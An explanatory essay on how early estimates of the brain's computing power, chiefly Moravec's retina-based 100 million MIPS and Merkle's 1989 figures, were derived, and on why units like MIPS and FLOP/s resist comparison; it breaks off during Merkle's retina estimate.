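# MIPS and Calculations per Second in Early Estimates of Brain Computation

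## What MIPS, FLOP/s and "calculations per second" measure

Estimates of the brain's computing power describe how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2×10^16 calculations per second in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Later writers often put such figures on one scale, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure for supercomputers. For example, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 in that unit and reproduces a table of older ones that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compiled in 2008. Elhefnawy (2022) describes the same practice among people who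 speculate about artificial intelligence and cites Kurzweil as an example.

Moravec counted computer instructions, Merkle counted several kinds of event in nerve tissue, and Kurzweil counted signals at the connections between nerve cells. None of them derived his figure in FLOP/s. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) rejected the standard units: "Neither the mip nor the megaflop seems quite appropriate." Whether the three figures can be compared on one scale depends on what each unit measures.

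The notation 10^14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^16 is two orders of magnitude larger than 10^14. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^8 × 10^6, or 10^14, instructions per second.

### Instructions and MIPS

An instruction is one elementary command to a processor. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, offers two examples: adding two 10-digit numbers, and storing the result at a given place in memory. A processor works to the ticks of an internal clock, and each instruction takes some number of ticks, so the instruction rate is

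MIPS = clock rate ÷ (average ticks per instruction × 1,000,000).

A processor's MIPS figure depends on the program it runs. Suppose a processor with a 40 MHz clock (40 million ticks per second) needs one tick for an addition and four to fetch a number from memory. It runs a program of only additions at 40 MIPS, but a program with equal numbers of additions and fetches averages 2.5 ticks per instruction and runs at 16 MIPS.

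Comparing two different machines is harder still, because one instruction on one machine may do the work of two or three on another. Engineers in the 1980s often used a relative rating instead. They timed a program on a reference computer and then on the machine in question, divided the first time by the second, and multiplied the result by the reference computer's agreed rating. The most common reference was the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that was rated at 1 MIPS. According to the textbook supplement *In More Depth*, people believed that rating for four years, until Joel Emer of DEC measured the VAX under a normal load and found that it executed half a million instructions per second. Later VAXes that executed 3 million instructions per second were still called 6-MIPS computers, because they ran six times as fast as the reference machine.

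Manufacturers also advertised peak MIPS, the rate for whichever mix of instructions takes the fewest clock cycles, even if that mix would be useless as a program. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Will Unveil Speedy Chip That Does 2 Jobs at Once* gave a new processor's peak rate of "up to" 66 million instructions per second.

By the 1990s many engineers were frustrated with MIPS as a unit. In *How to calculate MIPS from SPEC benchmark?*, Chang (1994) asked an online forum how to convert scores on SPEC, a suite of realistic test programs, into MIPS. John Mashey of Silicon Graphics called the question meaningless and wrote that the answer depended on whether she wanted the marketing figure, the VAX-relative figure or the internal peak. Andrew Harrison of Sun replied by comparing two of his company's workstations. The SPARCstation 2 was rated at 30 MIPS and the SPARCclassic at 60, but the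 SPARCclassic was only about 20% faster on SPEC's integer programs (26.3 against 22). Harrison attributed the inflated rating to good compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions, and to a MIPS test short enough to fit in the SPARCclassic's very small cache of fast memory.

So a rating in MIPS means little without its benchmark and reference machine. These discrepancies are factors of about two, which matter a lot when buying a workstation but much less when comparing estimates of the brain's computation, which span sixteen orders of magnitude.

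### FLOP/s and LINPACK

Computers store very large and very small numbers in floating-point form, as a string of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on a pair of such numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, includes addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers that occupy 64 binary digits (bits). Many chips run faster on 32-bit numbers, so a FLOP/s figure is incomplete unless the number of bits is given.

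FLOP/s came out of the supercomputer industry of the 1970s and 1980s. The industry's customers ran physical simulations and cared about arithmetic, so MIPS was the wrong measure for them. But FLOP/s was later misused, as MIPS had been. *In More Depth* reports that customers soon forgot which program a rating was based on, and that marketing departments began to quote peak rates.

The LINPACK benchmark measures FLOP/s on a specific task, solving a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. It began in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, with timings for 23 computers. It has been the basis of the TOP500 ranking since 1993, largely because, as TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains, results existed for almost every relevant machine. TOP500 bars Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the ordinary procedure,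 because it would distort the execution rate. A LINPACK score is therefore the rate at which a system does one task by a prescribed method, and TOP500 warns against reading it as a measure of the system's total performance.

### One chip, six speeds

These measures can differ widely for the same chip, as Intel's i860 processor shows. When Intel launched it in February 1989, the company set a clock target of 50 MHz and claimed 150 million operations per second, 100 million of them floating-point. Intel's *i860 64-Bit Microprocessor*, the data sheet from the same month, specified a clock of up to 40 MHz. In each clock cycle, the chip could finish one integer or control instruction and up to two floating-point results, because its adder and multiplier worked in parallel. NASA's Ames Research Center later installed a machine with 128 of these chips, which TOP500 lists with a theoretical peak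 of 5.12 billion FLOP/s and a LINPACK result of 2.60 billion. Dividing these two figures by 128 gives the per-chip values in the last two rows below.

| Speed of one i860 (millions per second) | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 150 operations | Integer and floating-point, peak, at the 50 MHz target | *In More Depth* |
| 100 FLOP | Floating-point only, peak, at the 50 MHz target | *In More Depth* |
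| 80 FLOP | 32-bit, peak, at 40 MHz | Intel |
| 60 FLOP | 64-bit, peak, at 40 MHz | Intel |
| 40 FLOP | 64-bit, peak in the supercomputer ranking | TOP500 |
| 20 FLOP | 64-bit, measured on LINPACK | TOP500 |

The highest figure is more than seven times the lowest, and even the two 64-bit peaks differ. A plausible reason is that the multiplier produced a 64-bit result only on every other tick. With the adder at full speed, the total is 60 million operations per second. But linear algebra needs about as many multiplications as additions, so the multiplier would limit the total to 40 million.

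Peak figures could also rank machines in the wrong order. Intel's launch claims made the i860 look more than five times as fast as a computer built around a rival processor, the 33 MHz R3000. When both were available for testing in early 1991, the SPEC programs ran about 15% faster on the R3000. Speed also depended on software. Lee (1991), in *Achieving High Performance on the i860 Microprocessor*, doubled the speed of an equation solver by replacing the compiler's output with hand-written routines. The launch figures also described a chip that was barely ready. In November 1989, a trade newsletter reported that Intel still lacked fully functional silicon (reprinted in MicroDesign Resources' *Arc of an Architecture*, 1997).

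### A weighted sum counted three ways

A small program makes the relation between the units concrete. Take 100 inputs x and 100 weights w, and compute

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

On a simple processor, each pass through the loop takes seven instructions, which fetch a weight, fetch an input, multiply them, add the product to the running sum, move to the next pair, check whether any pairs remain, and jump back to the start. Only the multiplication and the addition are floating-point operations. Engineers call the two together a multiply-accumulate and normally count it as two FLOP. The whole sum therefore takes 700 instructions, 200 FLOP, or 100 multiply-accumulates. Computing it ten times per second takes 0.007 MIPS, 2,000 FLOP/s, or 1,000 multiply-accumulates per second.

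The ratio of 7 to 2 to 1 depends on the program and the machine, so converting MIPS into FLOP/s requires assumptions about both. A processor with a single instruction for the multiply-accumulate, and another that checks and jumps at once, needs five instructions per pass, while the FLOP count stays at 200. A processor without floating-point hardware needs many integer instructions for each FLOP, which greatly increases the instruction count. If the programmer stores the weights and inputs as whole numbers, the loop still takes 700 instructions on the simple processor but contains no FLOP.

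FLOP counts also leave out the fetches from memory, which are two of the seven instructions here and often the slowest. Carlsmith, who uses FLOP/s as his unit, acknowledges that arithmetic units sit idle if numbers do not reach them in time, and that memory or communication is often the bottleneck in brain simulations. He sets the problem aside by assuming that the other resources are adequate.

### Neurons, impulses and synapses

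Neurons (nerve cells) receive signals mostly on branching extensions called dendrites and send them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires an impulse (also called a "spike" or "action potential"), a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. At the axon's endings, the impulse reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight.

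In this simplified picture, a neuron computes something close to the weighted sum above, so it is tempting to count operations at synapses. The number of operations per synaptic event depends on the model. If the model treats an impulse as either present or absent, each impulse requires one addition, of the synapse's weight to a running total. If the model represents activity as a firing rate, it must multiply the weight by the rate before adding, which is a multiply-accumulate. A model that follows the chemistry of the synapse needs many more operations for the same event.

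The human brain has roughly 100 billion (10^11) neurons. Carlsmith cites Azevedo and colleagues' 2009 count of about 86 billion in adult men. The number of synapses is less certain. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) used 100 trillion (10^14), and Merkle used 10^15. Merkle took 10 impulses per second as a typical firing rate, while Moravec noted that a neuron can produce up to 1,000.

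The retina is especially important in the early estimates. It is a paper-thin sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. The lens projects an image onto it, and the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons, carries its output to the brain. Each axon signals differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. Researchers understand this process comparatively well, and programmers had already written software for a similar task in robot vision.

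### Functional and counting estimates

Researchers get from such facts to a number for the brain in two broad ways. A functional estimate starts with a region whose job people can already program, such as the retina, and multiplies the computing that program needs by the ratio of the whole brain's size to the region's. A counting estimate multiplies the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signals per second through each connection. Carlsmith also uses the term "functional method". Counting estimates are a simple form of what he calls the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance.

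The two approaches have different sources of error. A functional estimate is too low if the program does only part of what the tissue does, and it can be too high or too low if the rest of the brain is unlike the sample. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight for roughly these reasons. A counting estimate is a product of several factors, so the tenfold gap between Moravec's and Merkle's synapse counts would change the result tenfold. It also assumes that impulses at synapses are the events that matter. Carlsmith lists other channels that may carry information, including chemicals that diffuse between cells, direct electrical junctions, and non-neuronal cells called glia.

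The method of estimation also determines the unit. A functional estimate is in whatever unit the programmer used to measure the program, which for Moravec was instructions. A counting estimate is in signals per second, and converting these to computer operations requires deciding how many operations one signal is worth. Kurzweil used "calculations per second" both for the rate of signal events at connections between neurons and as a general rating of machine speed. Moravec also used the phrase loosely, describing a medium-sized computer of 1980 as performing a million calculations per second and treating this as 1 MIPS.

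Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates also differ in what they assume engineers must reproduce. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes Kurzweil's figure as a conservative baseline that assumes engineers must copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level. Moravec expected them to find ways to do many things with less computation than the brain uses. Copying the circuits could require a different amount of computing than matching their performance, so converting both estimates to FLOP/s would not remove this difference.

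## Moravec's estimates from 1974 to 1998

In the early 1970s, Moravec was a graduate student working on computer vision at Stanford, where the laboratory's mainframe, a DEC PDP-10, was far too slow to process stereo images as they arrived. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that for his first estimate he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the switching in computer circuits. He got roughly 10^12 operations per second and wrote this up in 1974. The computers available to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ran at about 1 MIPS, a million times slower, and other researchers thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. Moravec later raised it tenfold twice, changing his method each time.

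### Counting switches

Moravec (1976) made a calculation of this kind in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing at any moment and can switch between the two about once per millisecond. He also assumed that the processing happens in the neurons and their connections, not in a more compact chemical code.

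To compare this with a computer, Moravec needed a unit that fits both. He took one from information theory, which measures in bits how many different things could happen next. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states, and each move takes t seconds, then

compute power = log₂(N) ÷ t bits per second.

Forty billion neurons can form 2^(40 billion) patterns of firing and not firing. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion, and dividing it by a thousandth of a second gives 4×10^13 bits per second.

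The PDP-10 executed about one instruction per microsecond. Each instruction could be one of 2^5 kinds and could involve one of 2^4 registers (small, fast stores inside the processor) and one of 2^18 memory locations. Adding the exponents gives 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec cut this to 8.5 million because many instructions can run in any order with the same result. His 1976 figure for the brain, 4×10^13 bits per second, makes it between 1.5 and 5 million times as powerful as the computer, which he rounded to about a million. A million PDP-10s execute 10^12 instructions per second, which is probably how the 1976 figure fits with the 10^12 operations per second that he remembered in 2004.

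Most of the millionfold gap arises because Moravec counted every switch of every neuron but only the instructions of the PDP-10, and a single instruction switches many components. He acknowledged this in the essay, writing that the processor could reach 10^12 bits per second if it had 100,000 components that each switched in 100 nanoseconds and if someone rewired it for each new task. On that basis, the brain's rate is only 40 times higher.

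The essay also estimates the computation needed for vision separately. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so Moravec treated the eye's output as an image of a million points, refreshed ten times per second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on such an image, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point. The visual system would then perform 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation, even with tightly hand-coded software, so matching human vision would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec then reduced this by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and settled on 100,000 machines.

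In *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, an expanded version of the essay, Moravec (1977) presented these as two derivations of the same factor of a million. They agree only loosely, because the second figure after the discount is 100,000 machines for vision alone, which is compatible with a million for the whole brain but hardly confirms it.

### The dispute with John McCarthy

Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. According to Moravec, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

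*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) confirms that Moravec proposed a million-fold increase in processing power. McCarthy doubted that current ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as fast. He thought that present computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the increase Moravec proposed.

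McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own arithmetic. If human vision applies a thousand operations to each image, and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, then the PDP-10 can fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. Nobody could do this because nobody knew which thousand operations to program. McCarthy therefore called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false".

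Moravec argued for speed mainly as an aid to research, and this objection does little to weaken his argument. His 1977 essay uses the example of his own program for steering a vehicle by television camera, which took several minutes to process each image. He often had to run the program on tens of images, which took hours, before he could judge a change to it. An idea that would probably have helped was not worth trying if it slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred. On this view, fast hardware matters because people find programs by trial and error, and each trial would take McCarthy's 44 hours.

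McCarthy and Moravec therefore disagreed more about what was holding AI back than about how much the brain computes. McCarthy thought Moravec's discount for skipping unnecessary operations was too small, but he offered no figure of his own.

The dispute continued in 1998, when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published comments on Moravec's article. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, not speed, so there was no particular reason to expect ability on those problems to rise with processing power. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. Most of human intelligence is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions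 of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. He granted that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, other bottlenecks would appear. His brain estimates concern the hardware and leave open how long the software would take.

### The retina in *Mind Children*

In the mid-1980s Moravec decided to present the argument more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children*, which appeared in 1988. He replaced the switching count with a functional estimate based on the retina. By his later account, the retina's detection of edges and motion took 10^9 operations per second. He extrapolated to the whole brain "by neuron count" and got 10^13.

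The last step doesn't fit the neuron counts that Moravec used in 1998. Those counts, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and an answer of 10^12, but he needed a ratio of 10,000 to get 10^13. His 2004 account gives the method but not the neuron counts. A count of 10^12 neurons for the brain would give the right ratio, and some estimates at the time were that high. A count of 10^7 for the retina would also work, and in 1976 Moravec had written of 10 million light-sensitive cells in the eye. He could also have compromised between the ratio by neuron count and the 100,000 that he later used for volume, since 10,000 is exactly midway between them in orders of magnitude. McCarthy, who commented on the manuscript in 1986, asked in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* for full references "so that readers can follow his tracks".

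The unit had also changed. The 1976 figure was in bits per second. In *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, Moravec restated the 1988 result as ten trillion "arithmetic operations" per second, or the work of ten thousand Cray supercomputers. The Social Science Research Council's online description of *Mind Children* gives the figure as ten trillion "calculations" per second. In 1998 Moravec explained the estimate in terms of computer instructions, only some of which are arithmetic, though a reader who knew only the phrase "arithmetic operations" could reasonably take it for a FLOP/s figure.

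### The calculation of 1998

Moravec's article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* gives every step of the retina argument, which has four inputs. The book *Robot* repeats the argument almost word for word in the passage reproduced as Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a motion in its own patch of the image. One image therefore involves a million detections.

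The retina processes about ten such images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.

A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion in a video image comparable to the retina's. Ten million detections per second take a billion instructions per second, so a computer must run at 1,000 MIPS to match the retina.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching its overall behaviour takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS. In full:

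10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The result is a product of its inputs, so an error in any input changes the result by the same factor. The fibre count comes from anatomy. The rate of ten per second is a simplification, since people can notice faster flicker. In his 1976 essay, Moravec attributed this ability to special detectors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 instructions and the factor of 100,000.

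Moravec describes the retina as a sheet less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At the full square centimetre, its volume is 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is 30,000 times as large, not 100,000. "Less than" allows the higher ratio, but only if the retina covers about a third of a square centimetre. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) described a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, this time measuring the detecting circuitry and leaving out the light-sensitive cells. He now calculated by mass, using 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue, which implies 0.02 grams of circuitry for the retina's 1,000 MIPS. A version in *Scientific American*, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, gives both the 0.02 grams and a brain 75,000 times heavier.

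| Version | Instructions per detection | Brain compared with retina | Brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 100 (implied) | 10,000 times | 10 million MIPS |
| 1998 article and *Robot* | about 100 | 100,000 times, by volume | 100 million MIPS |
| *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, 2000 | a few hundred | 75,000 times, by mass (implied) | almost 100 million MIPS |
| *Scientific American* | at least 100 | 75,000 times, by mass | 100 million MIPS, rounded |

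The final estimate hardly changed after 1998, although its inputs did. If "a few hundred" instructions means 300, the retina needs 3,000 MIPS and the brain 225 million. Moravec kept the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS" and scaled up from 1,000. A factor of two or three did not matter for predicting when cheap computers would match the brain, because he reckoned that the computing power available at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s. But with that much uncertainty, the 100 million MIPS figure has at most one significant digit.

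### Why volume replaced neuron count

Moravec's estimate for the brain rose tenfold from 1988 to 1998 only because he changed how he scaled up from the retina. His estimate for the retina stayed at a billion operations per second. In 2004 he explained that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than neurons in the retina, so counting neurons undervalues those in the brain.

Moravec had set out the underlying argument when Anders Sandberg objected, in the peer commentary, to the use of volume. Evolution can just as easily produce two small neurons as one twice as large, he wrote, because both options take the same materials and energy. Natural selection should therefore favor the most effective computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. In his example, one large neuron with 10,000 synapses could do as much computing as 50 small ones with 50 synapses each.

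Scaling by volume implies that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computing as a retinal one. A retina that does the work of 1,000 MIPS with 100 million neurons performs the equivalent of 10 instructions per neuron per second, while a brain that does the work of 100 million MIPS with 100 billion neurons performs 1,000. Moravec's argument makes a factor greater than one plausible, since larger neurons with more synapses can combine more signals, but it does not establish a factor of a hundred. Much of the brain's volume is wiring that carries signals from place to place, and if wiring contributes less to the computation than the retina's compact circuitry does, scaling by volume gives too high an estimate.

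Sandberg preferred the neuron ratio, which he put at between 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so on his assumption Moravec's estimate was too large. Sandberg instead concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

### Deep Blue and the memory check

Moravec used chess to check his estimate for the brain. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its specialised chips processed chess moves at a speed that Moravec equated with a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. He argued that the near-even match therefore supported the estimate.

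The argument's weakness is that nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. The figure of one thirtieth is just 3 million MIPS divided by 100 million MIPS. If Moravec had kept his 1988 estimate, the same match would have implied an efficiency of about one third, and a brain estimate of 10 billion MIPS would have implied one in 3,000. Most people have no firm intuition about which of these values is most plausible.

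At most, Kasparov's match with Deep Blue sets a lower limit on the brain's computing power. Kasparov could not devote more than his whole brain to chess, so if his play took as much computing as Deep Blue's, the brain is capable of at least 3 million MIPS. That would rule out Moravec's 1974 figure of 1 million MIPS but none of his later ones. It is doubtful, however, that Kasparov's play took that much computing. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed the rise of chess machines above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, and people do not explore sequences on that scale when they play. A better chess program could also match Kasparov on a slower machine, with no change in his brain. In addition, the 3 million MIPS figure is Deep Blue's equivalent speed for chess alone. Moravec noted that its general-purpose power was only about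 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec also used memory capacity to support his estimate. Computers had historically tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that each store about one byte would hold 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at the same ratio. In the peer commentary, Sandberg agreed that experience with neural models supported one byte per synapse. But Moravec himself explained that customers keep the ratio steady by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or on memory, and he listed machines that depart from it widely, such as video processors and time-lapse security cameras. There is no evident reason why the ratio should hold for nerve tissue, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

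### Copying a cell and doing its job

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 instructions per neuron per second seems very low for simulating a real neuron. A neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed impulses per second, which would leave one instruction for each. Moravec agreed that this is probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron. He explained that his estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of assemblies of about a thousand neurons.

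The two computing requirements can differ greatly, as illustrated by a claim from John Stevens in the April 1985 issue of *Byte* magazine, which a reader quoted in an online discussion of Moravec's article. Stevens wrote that completely simulating 10 milliseconds of a single nerve cell in the retina would require solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear differential equations 100 times, which would take at least several minutes on a Cray supercomputer. For the 10 million or more such cells in the eye, he estimated at least 100 years of Cray time.

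One hundred years is about 3 billion seconds, so this Cray would run some 300 billion times slower than the eye. Moravec put both the retina and one Cray at a billion operations per second, so by his figures a Cray could do the retina's work in real time. Crays of the period differed in speed, but by far less than a factor of 300 billion.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A detailed model of a neuron uses differential equations to describe how quantities such as the voltage at many points along the membrane and the flow of charged particles through it change over time. These quantities depend on one another, so the program has to solve for all of them together at each time step, here a tenth of a millisecond. If it uses the ordinary method for dense linear equations, the kind of problem that LINPACK times, one pass through 500 equations takes about (2/3) ×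 500³, or 83 million FLOP. Nonlinear equations usually need several passes per step. Even with one pass per step, simulating one cell for one second takes about 800 billion FLOP, while Moravec's retina program uses 10 instructions per cell per second.

His program needs so little computation because it doesn't simulate cells. It reads brightness values from a video image, combines those of neighbouring points or successive moments, and produces a number that indicates whether there is an edge or a movement. Neurons use voltages to reach that result, but a computer can reach it in other ways. Similarly, a program that simulates the circuits of a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 must follow the voltage and current in every transistor, perhaps for thousands of steps, whereas a program that only has to give the same answer can add the numbers in one instruction.

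Stevens's figure therefore does not refute Moravec's. It would be the relevant one for reproducing everything a retinal cell does, for example to study how a disease affects the cell. It would also matter if the cell's detailed physics turned out to affect the signals in the optic nerve in ways that no simpler program could reproduce.

In the peer commentary, Paul Hughes suggested that microtubules, protein filaments inside the cell, take part in the brain's computation, in which case Moravec would have to raise his figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison begins with the whole retina rather than with neurons. If a 1,000-MIPS computer delivers the same output as the retina, the estimate already covers whatever mechanisms the retina uses to produce it. This is an advantage of the functional method over counting, but the reply holds only if the program's output is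 the same.

### Does the program do all that the retina does?

Paul Grobstein, a biologist, discussed Moravec's article with his students. One of them, jrohwer, asked in *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans* whether the article could convince him. Grobstein answered that Moravec had presumed that the instructions needed for one retinal task among many were typical of the entire nervous system, which Grobstein doubted.

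The anatomy gives this some support. Moravec wrote of five distinct kinds of neuron in the retina (light-sensitive, horizontal, bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells). These are broad classes, and Kolb (2003) reports one to four types of horizontal cell, 11 types of bipolar cell and 22 to 30 types of amacrine cell, depending on the species. A tissue with so many specialised parts probably does more than basic edge detection. However, we can't tell from the number of cell types how much more computing this takes, because variants of one operation may add very little computation to a program.

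Moravec acknowledged in the peer commentary that the retina has other functions, such as adapting to enormous variations in light, and claimed that a 1,000-MIPS computer could achieve similar performance on a million-point image. His only condition was that the retina does not provide "results no one yet suspects". If each fibre's signal took 1,000 instructions to compute, the estimate for the brain would rise to a billion MIPS.

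Grobstein's own alternative was much higher but contained a unit error. He guessed, "for fun", that the brain has 10^12 neurons and that each processes a million instructions per second, and gave the total as 10^18 MIPS. The product is 10^18 instructions per second, or 10^12 MIPS. His guess was therefore ten thousand times Moravec's figure, not the ten billion times implied by his stated total. He also allowed each neuron a million signals per second, whereas Moravec had allowed a thousand.

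### The task or the programmer's economy

The figure of 100 instructions per detection comes from Moravec's experience with robot vision and is older than the retina argument. In 1976 his hand-coded program needed 160 seconds to process a million-point image. At a million instructions per second, that is 160 instructions per point. The similar figure in 1998 suggests that his estimate of the computation such an operation needs on an ordinary computer had stayed fairly stable. *Ripples and Puddles*, a 2000 Edge essay, gives "over 100 calculations" for each assessment and also applies this to the visual cortex.

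But Moravec explained in 1977 that the number depends heavily on how people write the program. The same algorithm in interpreted Lisp, which AI researchers found much easier to work in, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. If the computers' components were rewired specifically for the job, far fewer would have been enough, "perhaps only one". The same task could thus require anything from one machine's worth of parts to 10 million PDP-10s, depending on the design effort.

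Moravec chose the point on this scale that corresponds to an efficient program on a general-purpose computer. This makes sense for estimating when such computers could control a humanlike robot. But the figure of 100 instructions depends on the program and the processor, so it is not a property of the retina itself. A better algorithm would lower it, as would a processor whose instructions do more work.

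Moravec had no program for the rest of the brain that he could make more efficient. His experience with vision software extended to tasks such as finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, which took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would have needed some 10,000 MIPS to run at a useful speed. Beyond that, he wrote, "the data fades". His estimate for the whole brain is ten thousand times higher than that 10,000 MIPS.

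### Is the retina typical?

Moravec told Sandberg that the retina is untypical and that he would have used another structure if he had had a convincing computational equivalent for one. He also recognized that his estimate of 100 million MIPS could be too high or too low. Vision is very important to survival, and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through it, so evolution may have packed more computing into each cubic millimetre there than elsewhere. That would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain need not be transparent, so evolution had more freedom there and may have produced better solutions, which would make the estimate too low.

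Critics disagreed about whether scaling up from the retina overestimates or underestimates the brain's computing power. According to the Foresight Institute's post, the retina is probably highly optimised, does not learn and, unlike the brain, does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring. The post gives a range of 10 to 100 trillion operations per second, with Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound. Sandberg thought the cortex could have much more computing power than the retina, because its neurons form a dense three-dimensional network while the retina has to be flat. Neither side could say how large the effect of these differences was. The objection about learning may well be the most serious, because the computation needed to detect edges with fixed rules does not show how much is needed to change those rules through experience.

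Moravec answered such doubts in his 2000 article by calling the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Sandberg had already proposed an alternative in 1998. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to about 1% of the others, for 10^14 links. At 100 impulses per second and one instruction per impulse, the cortex would need 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec, whose own 1974 estimate had relied on counting switching events, replied that such counts are not a very useful way to measure computation, because the amount of switching needed for a given result can vary enormously with the structure of the system.

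## Merkle's three estimates of 1989

Ralph Merkle was a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center when he posted his article to the newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989. He thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops suited the brain, so he looked for a unit based on what nerve tissue does. One candidate was the synaptic operation, a single impulse arriving at a single synapse. He also proposed measuring the total distance that all the impulses in the brain travel in a second. He reasoned that as the switching elements in computers get faster and smaller, moving signals between them becomes a major limit on speed. Impulses in the brain also have to travel, and every millimetre uses energy.

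Merkle made three calculations, and each came out in a different unit.

### Synapses times impulses

Merkle's shortest estimate is a count of synaptic operations. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second each to get 10^16 operations per second.

Merkle had been more cautious about such counts eight months earlier. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), he reported that estimates of the number of synapses ran from 10^13 to 10^15 and called estimates of the brain's raw hardware "rather poor". The brain is highly redundant, he wrote, so not all of its synapses necessarily add to its memory. He preferred the work of the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had measured how much people remember and estimated a lifetime total of about 10^9 bits, at least ten thousand times less than the synapse counts suggested.

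The same worry applies to computation, because several synapses may carry the same signal for reliability. In 1989 Merkle nevertheless used the top of the range for the number of synapses. The bottom of the range would have given 10^14 operations per second.

### The retina in analog additions

Merkle's functional estimate starts, like Moravec's, from the retina. The cells whose axons form the optic nerve mostly perform what neuroscientists call a centre-surround computation, which compares the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. Merkle assumed that this takes about 100 analog adds, which are additions of continuous signals such as voltages, and that each cell repeats it about 100 times per second. He cited a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher. With a million axons in the optic nerve,

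100 analog adds × 100 per second × 10^6 axons = 10^10 analog adds per second.

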